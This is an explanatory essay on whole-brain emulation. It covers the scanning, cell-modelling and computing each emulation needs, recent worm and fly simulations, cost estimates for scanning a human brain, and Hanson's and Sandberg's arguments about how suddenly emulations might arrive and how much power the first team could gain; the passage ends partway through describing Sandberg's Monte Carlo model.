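# Brain scanning and the economics of whole-brain emulation: copies of the first person scanned and the power of the first team

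## What is a whole-brain emulation, and what does it take to make one?

A whole-brain emulation, also called an "upload" or an "em", is a running computer model of one particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. It would have the person's memories, skills and habits, so it could do much of their work, at least at a desk. Nobody has made one of a human being. Neuroscientists want emulations mainly for experiments, because they could stop, alter and restart a model in ways that are impossible with a living brain. Economists became interested because an emulation would be a computer file, which costs very little to copy.

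In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared emulating a brain to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port an old tax program without knowing any tax law, but she has to know what each instruction in its language does. Similarly, the maker of an emulation would need a good model of each small unit of the brain, such as a cell, and a record of every unit's state and connections, but would not need to understand how the units together produce a joke or a legal opinion. Hanson argued that adequate models of the units must exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite and because brains keep working despite small disturbances, though he allowed that the models may be hard to find.

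Most current AI is made the other way round. A language model starts as a network whose design owes little to brain anatomy, and training adjusts it until its output resembles human text. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares this to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Training such a model on one person's writing could produce a fair imitation of that person, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) would not count it as an emulation. The report gives the example of a model trained on a diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions. The model will most likely make up something plausible if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The report calls a model that only matches outputs a simulation, and keeps "emulation"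 for one that matches them through the same internal causes. The difference would matter to an employer, because most jobs sooner or later bring up a situation that no record of the person covers.

The economic argument requires only that an emulation behave like the original person. Whether it would be conscious, or would be the same person, is a separate dispute.

### A scan, cell models and a computer

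A neuron is a nerve cell. Signals from other neurons push its voltage up or down, and when the voltage passes a threshold, a typical neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on the next. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A connectome is a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

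Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, names three requirements for an emulation. The first is a scan that records one brain's cells, connections and chemistry in fine detail. At present this means fixing a dead brain with chemicals, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging every slice. The process destroys the brain, and nobody can yet do it for a whole human brain. The second is a set of cell models, the rules for how each type of cell turns its inputs into outputs and changes in its own state. Researchers work out these rules largely from living tissue, by recording active neurons and by stimulating some to see how others respond. The third is a large amount of fast, parallel computing.

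Even a perfect scan of a brain is not enough to emulate it without models of how its cells behave. The connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but it leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of the cells on either side, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The usual example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a model that does everything the worm does. Part of the reason is that signals often don't pass between the worm's neurons as the wiring predicts, which a group found in 2023 by measuring 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the difference to chemical signals that travel outside the synapses.

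Good cell models without a scan would fail in a different way, because the resulting brain would not be a copy of any particular person. Researchers at Fudan University in China came close to this in 2024, though with simplified cells. They simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so about five minutes of brain time took some ten hours. They had to guess the wiring, which according to Schons they extrapolated from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. Computers of roughly the right size therefore already exist. But if a person's memories are stored in the pattern of individual synapses, the model could not have contained any of that researcher's memories.

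Cell models also differ in whether they allow learning. The simpler ones cover only how a neuron responds from one moment to the next, and keep every synapse at the strength it had when scanned. In a living brain, synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and over longer periods new ones grow and old ones disappear, which neuroscientists call plasticity. An emulation without plasticity might answer questions from what the person already knew, but it would keep no lasting memory of answering them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore include full plasticity in their definition of a "minimal brain emulation", alongside an accurate connectome and neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. Hanson's economic account also depends on plasticity, because its emulations learn new trades. With fixed synapses, they could practise only the trade their original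 knew when scanned.

How much biological detail an emulation needs is an open question. Hanson asks only for models "good enough" to give the same broad behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues set a much higher standard and say that only experiments can settle which details matter. The experiments so far have been on small animals.

### What worms and flies have shown

The leading worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in a body with 96 muscles. Its only behaviour is crawling towards an attractive target, in the same zigzags as real worms. Its makers tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, so the wiring map alone did not determine the result. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that join a nervous system to a body, also describes a simulated zebrafish larva, which researchers used to study how the fish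 responds to moving scenery.

Modelling has gone further with the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled some 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain and gave them all the same simple rule. When a neuron fires, the voltage of each neuron it connects to rises or falls by *W* × *n*, where *n* is the number of synapses between the two. The direction depends on the chemical the first neuron appears to release. *W* is a single constant for the whole brain, and was the only number the team could adjust. They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether the neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube would fire. It fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled ones. They also tested the model's predictions on living flies. The model predicted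 that 11 of 106 cell types could set off the feeding movement, and 10 of those 11 did so when the team activated them with light. So did 4 of the other 95.

This is a strong result for a model with one adjustable parameter, but it is narrow because the model has no learning or neuromodulation, and all its neurons stay silent until stimulated.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is now head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In the company's video, the fly walks to some food, stops to clean itself, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), only a small set of neurons carries commands from brain to body, and the legs move under separate controllers that the company trained to imitate the walk of real flies. Within two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist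 at the University of Washington, and her team raised an objection. They had connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk, according to *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. If a worm's connectome can be trained to make a fly's body walk, then walking is poor evidence that a simulation has copied a fly. Shiu largely agreed, and told the magazine that the model "is not a full blown copy of a fly".

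In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Google and the Janelia research campus had worked on the map for a decade. Hobbyists immediately posted videos of "fly brains" playing computer games. Mineault reviewed the demonstrations whose code was public and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most did not run the full loop from senses to movement, and some added so many trained components that the connectome hardly mattered.

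The best answer yet to Brunton's objection came a month later, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the map of a female fly without training any part of the model. They kept the settings of the 2024 model and connected the brain to the body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. The simulated fly got around obstacles to reach 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and sign of its connections, the figure fell to 18%. When they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, it fell to 2%. The particular wiring clearly mattered, although a hand-written rule controlled the stepping.

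The failures are also useful because they show what the scan missed. Minnick and colleagues first tested 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known, and only seven passed. The escape reflex did not reach the jump muscle until they added by hand an electrical junction that the map omits. Software had misjudged the chemistry of one pair of cells from the images, so in the model the pair excited neighbours that it inhibits in a real fly. Any odour activated 68% of the cells in the model's centre for smell memory, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until they reduced one class of synapse to 0.15 of its mapped strength. That correction also let them teach the simulated fly to avoid an odour it had been approaching, once they added a rule, known from laboratory work, by which dopamine weakens certain synapses. The map did not contain this rule, as one would expect if scans and cell models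 are separate problems.

The fly results make it more believable that a scan and rough cell models can produce real behaviour. They provide very little evidence about whether a scan can capture what one person has learned in a lifetime, which is the part an employer would be paying for. Any fly can find food by smell, and Mineault notes that fly brains are wired much alike from one individual to the next, and that this wiring does much of what learning does in the mammalian cortex.

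### Copies and what they cost

Suppose a brain can be emulated. The emulation is then a file containing the model and the current state of every part. When someone loads the file on a second computer, there are at first two identical minds, as Hanson pointed out in 1994. Both remember the same childhood, but they diverge as they have different experiences. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer can start on a contract immediately, without first growing up or going to law school. The person scanned is the template, and all the copies that descend from one template form a clan, a term from Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016).

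A fixed cost is paid once, however many copies follow, like the cost of recording an album. The copying cost is what each further copy adds, which is almost nothing for an album download. For an emulation, the fixed cost is the scan and any training afterwards. Hanson expected training to be priced like software, with copies selling for well above what each one costs to supply until the initial outlay is recovered. The album comparison is limited because every working copy of a mind also needs a computer and electricity for as long as it works.

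The other idea is lumpy progress, in which a few large steps bring most of the gain. Emulation may be more like a bridge, which carries nobody until the last span is in place, than a road, which gets more useful with each kilometre built. Hanson thought that a model that was nearly right, but got something like the hormones that regulate emotion wrong, would probably go mad or attempt suicide, so nobody would hire it.

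### The argument for first-mover power

Hanson has developed the argument since 1994. Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg, Peter Eckersley and Nick Bostrom later took it up, with more attention to power and safety. Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote the 2008 technical roadmap that Zanichelli and colleagues set out to update. The argument applies only if emulations come before any other software that can do the same work, a condition Hanson put into the title of his first paper on it. If that condition holds, the argument runs as follows.

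1. **Success may be sudden.** An emulation needs a scan, cell models and computers all together, so the arrival of the last one could turn a useless model into a capable worker within a short time. If computing power is already plentiful by then, a situation known as a hardware overhang, many copies can run at once.
2. **Copying is cheap.** After somebody has paid to scan and train one template, each further worker costs only the machine and the power to run it.
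3. **The first templates fill the jobs.** Employers will want copies of the most productive people available, and the earliest ones will have a head start in experience. Hanson imagined a few hundred people, out of seven billion, supplying most of the new society in trillions of copies.
4. **The first team gains power.** The lead project, meaning the first team to produce a working human emulation, would control a workforce that it could enlarge as fast as it could obtain computers, while its rivals still had nothing to copy.
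5. **Deals can limit that power.** If the teams, their investors or their governments agree beforehand to share the gains, the winner takes less and the losers keep something, which also weakens the reason to race.

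## How big a job is scanning one human brain, and who is working on it?

The cost of the scan is easier to estimate than the cost of the other two things an emulation needs, because laboratories already scan small pieces of brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger.

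### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The work starts at death, when technicians pump fixative chemicals through the blood vessels to hold the brain's structure in place. With laboratory animals, this is part of killing them. The technicians then remove the brain and cut it into pieces about a millimetre thick, because chemicals soak into tissue slowly and only small samples fit in the microscopes. Larger brains are harder to cut smoothly.

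The images have to be extremely fine because the thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers therefore usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres.

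Electron microscopy avoids this limit by using electrons instead of light. Laboratories stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out, then typically cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image them one by one. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so cutting it from front to back at 30 nanometres would produce more than five million sections. The images show the outline of every neuron and its synapses, but only in shades of grey. They show little about a cell's receptors and ion channels, which affect how strong a synapse is and how easily the cell fires. They also tend to miss gap junctions, which are electrical contacts between cells like the one Minnick and colleagues had to add by hand.

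Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can show finer detail. Researchers embed a thin section in a gel that swells in water, and loosen the proteins so that the tissue stretches evenly with the gel. Routine methods enlarge it 4 to 16 times in each direction. At 16 times, the volume grows about 4,000-fold, so a human brain would fill about five cubic metres. Antibodies carrying coloured dyes can then mark chosen proteins, including receptors. In 2025, researchers used a version called LICONN to trace neurons in mouse cortex, with a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. However, large pieces of tissue distort as they swell, and each set of dyes needs another round of staining and imaging.

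Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so modellers would have to infer how each cell behaves from its structure and its proteins. If a team discovered after the scan that it had failed to stain an important protein, it could not go back, because scanning would have destroyed the brain. A team would therefore want to practise on whole mouse brains first, and no one has yet mapped even one at this level of detail.

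### Tracing and correcting

Software lines up the images and groups the voxels into cells. With images 20 nanometres apart, a fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them, and a mistake in any one can break the fibre in two or join it to the wrong neuron. People then look for these errors and correct them in a step called proofreading.

In the human sample, proofreading took experts over 3.5 hours per neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that speed, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. This estimate may be too low, because the sample was a slab 0.17 millimetres thick and most of each neuron's branches lay outside it. One neuron in the mouse cortex can take 40 hours. The estimate could also be too high, because 69 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebellum,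 and most of those are small and simple.

Proofreading has also improved the fastest. In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that proposes many ways of joining the fragments and scores each result on whether it has the shape of a real neuron. It made proofreading about 84 times faster on good images. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would take about 7 million hours and a human brain 18 billion. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreaders, the mouse would cost about $75 million and the human $180 billion. So PATHFINDER may already have made proofreading a mouse brain affordable, but a human brain would be affordable only if the software needed almost no human help. Schons reports that many experts expect this soon.

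E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into a brain, where each neuron makes its own combination. Software can then match two fragments of one neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with these markers than with a single colour. The method would be hard to use for scanning a particular person, because the viruses have to infect the neurons while the person is alive, and one of the better viruses that doctors could give through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

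### The arithmetic for a human brain

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and record up to 200 million voxels a second, after allowing for stoppages. At that speed, one microscope would take about 80 years to scan the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues express this as twenty microscopes running for four years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that twenty microscopes would take about five years.

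A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in four years, a project would need 48,000 microscopes, and only a handful of facilities own more than a few of the kind required.

The same calculation works for expansion microscopy. LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, on a fairly inexpensive microscope that recorded 17 million voxels a second. The ExA-SPIM microscope, also designed for expanded tissue, records 946 million a second, about 56 times as many.

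| Method | Voxels per second | Tissue per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 200 million | 6 mm³ | 190,000 |
| Expansion as LICONN did it in 2025 | 17 million | 1.3 mm³ | 900,000 |
| LICONN's detail at ExA-SPIM's speed | 946 million | 75 mm³ | 16,000 |

The machine in the last row did not exist in 2025, so the figure of 16,000 is a target rather than a measurement. ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth, which is far too coarse to follow every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues think combining LICONN's chemistry with faster optics is the clear way to scale up, and nothing in principle seems to rule that out.

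The electron microscope figure is optimistic too. The Allen Institute in Seattle has a five-year project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two of these microscopes. That works out at one microscope-year per cubic millimetre, about six times slower than the rate in the table. Some of the five years will go on developing the method, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Costs are less certain than times. An advanced electron microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. If each one lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years would cost roughly $50 billion to $950 billion. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse wiring map by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for a first human map, near the bottom of this range. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, which would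 bring the total to $1.7 trillion or more. A factory with tens of thousands of identical machines would presumably pay less per hour than today's laboratories do, but $100 billion still looks optimistic for electron microscopy.

Expansion microscopy would be much cheaper if the faster machine worked. Each ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost up to $4 billion and could finish the scan in a year. That figure excludes tissue preparation, extra rounds of staining, data storage and proofreading. If a technician spent two hours preparing each cubic millimetre, preparation alone would keep about 1,200 people busy for that year.

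The largest technology companies could probably store the images from a scan of one human brain if they were compressed. The raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of total storage worldwide in 2025. Existing compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes.

One group, the SYNAPSE collaboration, intends to scan a whole human brain. It is coordinating about ten synchrotrons, large machines that produce intense X-rays, to image the brain at 300 nanometres. Each voxel would cover 27,000 times the volume of a voxel in a 10-nanometre scan. At the speed the collaboration has reached, a cubic millimetre a minute, the job would take a little over two years. The scan would show where cells are and where the long fibres run, but it would not show synapses, and the collaboration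 has no plans to scan more finely.

### A field of a few hundred people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Including people in related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, the total is probably no more than 5,000. Spending specifically on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, the $4 billion for microscopes would equal more than 130 years of the field's spending.

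Much of the money for scanning comes from funders of ordinary neuroscience. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a five-year, $150 million programme of eleven projects to develop ways to map connections across whole brains. The Allen Institute's project is one of these and received about $6.1 million in its first year. Another is a $33 million project led by Harvard, with Google among its partners, to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the Harvard project's funding, though the technical work has apparently continued without it. In The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), many neuroscientists expressed deep anxiety about American funding cuts.

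The laboratories with the most finished work are those that mapped flies and fish. Google and the Janelia campus mapped the male fly together. They have also worked with Harvard to record some 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva and then scan the same animal, a project that has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Such paired data are rare, and valuable because modellers can use them to check predictions based on a neuron's structure against its recorded activity. Few organisations pursue emulation for its own sake. Two that do are Eon Systems and the Carboncopies Foundation, a small non-profit that asks readers of its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), for donations to pay for hardware and software.

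Companies that make brain implants have raised far more than those working on brain scanning, because investors can already see a medical market in paralysed and blind patients. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion, including commitments, for 31 selected companies, of which $1.24 billion is Neuralink's.

### Who would pay for better scanners?

Computers improved quickly because sales for accounting, games and phones paid for each new generation of chips. Brain modellers benefited without having to fund that development. Schons notes that gaming hardware can now run a model of every neuron in a fly.

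Brain scanning has had no market comparable to the one for computer chips, and its costs have fallen more slowly. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The cost has halved roughly every five years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost to fall by another factor of 10,000, to about one cent per neuron, which would take about 70 years at the same rate. This trend is only a rough guide to how fast a small field progresses without outside customers. Neurons differ between worms and flies, mammalian neurons cost more to map than either, and PATHFINDER shows that a single advance can cut costs as much as decades of the earlier trend.

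These scanning methods have some customers. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, now runs a project at the University of Vermont to offer electron microscopy to biologists who have no access to it. He plans to take on many smaller jobs that other researchers ask for, rather than another "Mount Everest", as he explains in The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Expansion microscopy has spread well beyond brains. Zhuang and Shi use it to map proteins and fats inside cells in *Landscape expansion microscopy reveals interactions between membrane and phase-separated organelles* (2026). Nikon, which sells microscopes, promoted the technique to biologists in November 2026 with *Seeing is Believing!!*, a free online seminar by a cancer researcher.

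Medicine might become a larger market. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), researchers could use digital brain models to study how neurological diseases arise. Zanichelli and colleagues add that doctors could try psychiatric and neurological treatments on a model before testing them on living subjects. But these sales require working models, so they cannot pay for the first ones.

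Existing customers should do most to improve the gels, dyes, cameras and tracing software that every user needs. This favours expansion microscopy over electron microscopy, because thousands of laboratories can afford the instruments that expansion requires. These customers will not pay to scan a whole human brain, since a cell biologist needs only a few cells, a brain laboratory needs perhaps a few cubic millimetres, and even the NIH programme aims no higher than a mouse. Someone who wants a human scan would have to pay for the thousands of microscopes and the staff to run them. Until a government, a company or a very rich donor decides to do that, the industry will probably stay small while its tools improve.

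### Schons's estimates

Schons has estimated the cost and timing of the whole project, including the scan, the cell models and the computing. The first step is an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, which Schons expects within three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, a first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s.

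Schons calls these figures optimistic and gives them wide error bars. Either emulation could easily cost ten times as much, which would bring the human one to as much as several hundred billion dollars. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. The estimate of tens of billions also assumes that scanning gets cheaper. At present prices, Schons estimates that the wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, with further brains costing tens of billions each.

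There is some reason to take the optimism seriously, because the estimated cost of mapping a mouse brain's wiring has fallen sharply in three years. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the job to take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes and PATHFINDER, though no one has yet carried out that plan. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

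Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as recent progress might suggest. Software can take over tracing, but the tissue still has to soak, swell and pass under a microscope, and a long series of such steps can be delayed at many points.

The main difficulty for the economic argument is that these dates refer to emulations of a generic human rather than a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any one person's memories or professional training. An emulation that could take over a particular lawyer's work would need a complete scan of that lawyer's brain. Schons regards this as a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.

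## Why might the first success come as a surprise?

Schons forecasts a series of emulation projects, each larger than the last. Hanson nevertheless expects the economic effects to come abruptly, because employers get almost nothing from the work until somebody finishes it. An abrupt change need not be a surprise, since a town may know years ahead when its new bridge will open. Whether the first emulation would surprise people depends mostly on whether scanning, cell models or computing is ready last.

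### All or nothing

Hanson calls emulation an "all-or-nothing" technology, whereas most machines are useful long before they are good. He told the journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers have already made working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain, such as ears and hands. Those replacements are crude, but people use them anyway because a healthy brain learns to cope with their faults. An emulation with faults in the brain itself has no healthy brain to compensate for them.

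Steady progress on the parts of an emulation can produce a jump in the performance of the whole. Suppose a job needs 20 separate mental abilities, and an emulation has each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others. It has all 20 with probability *p*²⁰, so raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance that it can do the job from about 12% to about 82%.

Real brains can probably tolerate more damage than this, since many people hold down jobs after a minor stroke. But an error in a cell model affects every cell of that type at once, whereas a minor stroke damages only a small area. In the fly simulation by Minnick and colleagues, one such error disrupted the response to almost every odour. An unfinished emulation may still do some things well, but probably not enough for anyone to hire it.

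Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives another reason to expect a jump. She thinks technology nearly always improves smoothly, but that the makers of an emulation would be "stealing" a design instead of working one out. Evolution has already designed the brain, so whoever first copies one gets the complete design at once. Grace imagines an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People could spend years improving their lock-picking tools without getting any nanotechnology, and then one day get all of it.

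Others in the discussion suggested precedents, such as the nuclear bomb, which was far more powerful than any earlier bomb. Another was the breaking of a cipher called Nimbus. Its designer thought this would require trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, but analysts did it in about 2¹⁰ steps. However, Nimbus was less than a year old at the time, and the person who offered the example added that old, well-studied ciphers rarely fail this way. The example may therefore not apply to the brain, which is already very well studied.

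A third participant doubted that copying the brain and understanding it are so separate. Partial understanding could reduce the computing an emulation needs, reproduce some features of human thought, or suggest principles for other kinds of AI. Some of the value would then arrive before a working emulation. This participant still thought emulation unusually likely to produce a big jump if achieved, but less likely to be achieved, because researchers might first use what they had learned from brains in other software.

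The field's small size adds to the uncertainty. When many independent projects each contribute a little, their good and bad luck largely cancels out. With *n* projects of equal size, the typical deviation from the expected total, as a share of that total, falls as 1/√*n*, so it is a tenth as large for 400 projects as for four. Emulation has only a few hundred researchers, and a single result can advance the whole field, as Google's PATHFINDER did in proofreading.

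### How Hanson can also believe in small steps

Hanson is an unexpected person to make this case, because he has argued for years that AI will not advance by sudden leaps. Studies of innovation generally find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and he sees no sign that computer science differs. As one indication, he points to research showing that when each paper's citation count is divided by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same curve in most disciplines. If a field depended on a few giant discoveries, he would expect a few papers to receive an unusually large share of its citations.

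These views are compatible because research can advance in small steps while its value to employers jumps. Microscopes get cheaper and tracing programs make fewer mistakes, but no emulation can be put to work until all the parts are good enough together. The atomic bomb was similar, since many small advances in physics and engineering added nothing to its explosive power until the whole device worked.

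Hanson thinks other software differs from emulations because it consists of many separately useful tools, suited to different tasks. Emulations would all share one basic design, which could do any job a person does. This contrast is weaker now than when he drew it, because a single language model can do many kinds of work. But his argument about emulation depends only on the product being worth little until it is finished and a great deal afterwards.

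Hanson has said less about the moment of arrival. In his 2012 talk, he deliberately set aside "the surprise" and described the world after things had settled down. Elsewhere he has extrapolated from the arrival of farming and industry to suggest that, within about five years, the economy could go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few weeks or months. He admits that this rests on very few data points. When someone in the 2012 audience asked whether such growth would tear society apart, Hanson replied that growth can go no faster than people adapt. So even in his account, a "sudden" change seems to take a few years, although a working emulation could replace a useless one much faster.

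### When computing comes last

The order in which the three technologies arrive affects both how sudden the change is and how many people are available to copy. Much of the analysis starts from hardware overhang, which Sandberg (2010) explains in *Why early singularities are softer*, in connection with a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If computing is the obstacle, the first success will take nearly all the computing its makers can afford, leaving little for copies. If the obstacle is something else, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers are stuck, so when they succeed they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. The talk was about AI in general, but Sandberg noted that an emulation project stuck on neuroscience would face the same problem.

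The first human emulation would be easiest to foresee if computing were the last requirement to be met. Laboratories would already have emulated small animals, and it would be clear that a human brain needed only a bigger computer. People could estimate from price trends when somebody could afford one. The first emulations would also be slow, because running a brain at a tenth of natural speed takes about a tenth of the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, a project could afford an emulation at a hundredth of natural speed about 13 years before it could afford one at full speed.

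The first emulations would also be too expensive for ordinary work. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, supposes that a project might spend up to $1 billion on computing, and that an emulation starts to compete with human workers at roughly $1 million. At the same rate, the price would take about 20 years to fall that thousandfold. More people could volunteer for scanning during those years, so the first few people scanned would not have much of a head start as templates.

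### When scanning comes last

If scanning is the last technology to be ready, computers will already be cheap and the cell models will already work in animals. The first person scanned could then be copied as many times as there are machines to run the copies. Sandberg expects that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations. There may be very few templates at first, because with expansion microscopy, sixteen thousand of the fast microscopes that developers hope to build would need a year to scan one brain. If they then started on a second person, every emulation in the world would be a copy of the first person for another year.

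The economic change would be very sudden, but the preparations would be hard to hide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) describes scanning a human brain as feasible but always "a large physical undertaking". Competitors and governments would notice somebody buying thousands of microscopes and hiring the staff to run them. They could probably predict the date of the first success to within a year or two, even without a comparable project of their own.

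### When cell models come last

Cell models are the most likely source of a real surprise. Sandberg warns that a neuroscience breakthrough could come after a long period in which most people thought the field had made no progress and saw no reason to watch it. Work on the roundworm has already given people reason to think this. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported no progress on emulating the worm in the ten years after a 2011 review. The fly simulations that could find food followed within a few years.

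A team might also find the missing rules in data it already had, without building anything that outsiders could see. It also could not count on getting a faster answer by hiring more people. Sandberg thinks 10,000 AI researchers probably cannot do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before. Research on cell models has the same difficulty, and living tissue makes the experiments slower.

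One advantage of this order is that many people may already have been scanned. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations could then start at the same time. They call this prediction weaker than their others and more dependent on the scenario. If a hundred people had been scanned by the time the cell models were ready, employers could choose from a hundred templates, and no single person would have a year's head start.

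Cost is a reason to doubt that so many scans would already exist. Somebody would have had to pay for them before they were useful, and no existing customer for brain scanning wants a scan of a whole human brain. Storing them would also be expensive. Until scientists know which details matter, they cannot safely reduce the images to a smaller description of the brain, so they would have to keep the compressed images, at about 20 exabytes a person. Images of a hundred people would take up two zettabytes, an eighth of the world's estimated storage in 2025. That smaller description could take up only about two petabytes per brain, since *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses.

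The stored scans might also not show a protein that the finished cell models need. Preserved brains would be safer, because technicians could choose the stains once they knew what to look for. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first emulations might be of people who had paid to have their bodies frozen after death. But if only preserved brains were available, someone would still have to scan them after the cell models were finished, so scanning would be the last step after all.

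Hanson and his Oxford colleagues mostly prefer the same order. *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, an online post about whether to help fund a worm model, describes Hanson as wanting more research on cell models, ideally at the expense of faster computers. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is safer if it happens sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Developing scanning first, then cell models, then computing would satisfy all these preferences. This order gives the most warning and leaves time to scan many people. But nobody controls the order, and far more money goes into computing than into the other two.

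### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg tried to estimate how likely each order is with a Monte Carlo model, which means a program that runs the same calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run, emulation arrives when the slowest of the three technologies does:

*T* = max(*T*computing, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience)

He sampled the level of biological detail an emulation needs from a range centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and calculated the computing power required from that. The project's computing budget fell between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely. He fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of historical data on computing prices, so that progress eventually levels off. He assumed serious scanning research could start at any time in the next 30 years and would then take around ten years, give or take ten, by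 analogy with the Human Genome Project. Neuroscience research started at the same time, but he gave its duration a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, because he saw no good way to predict it.

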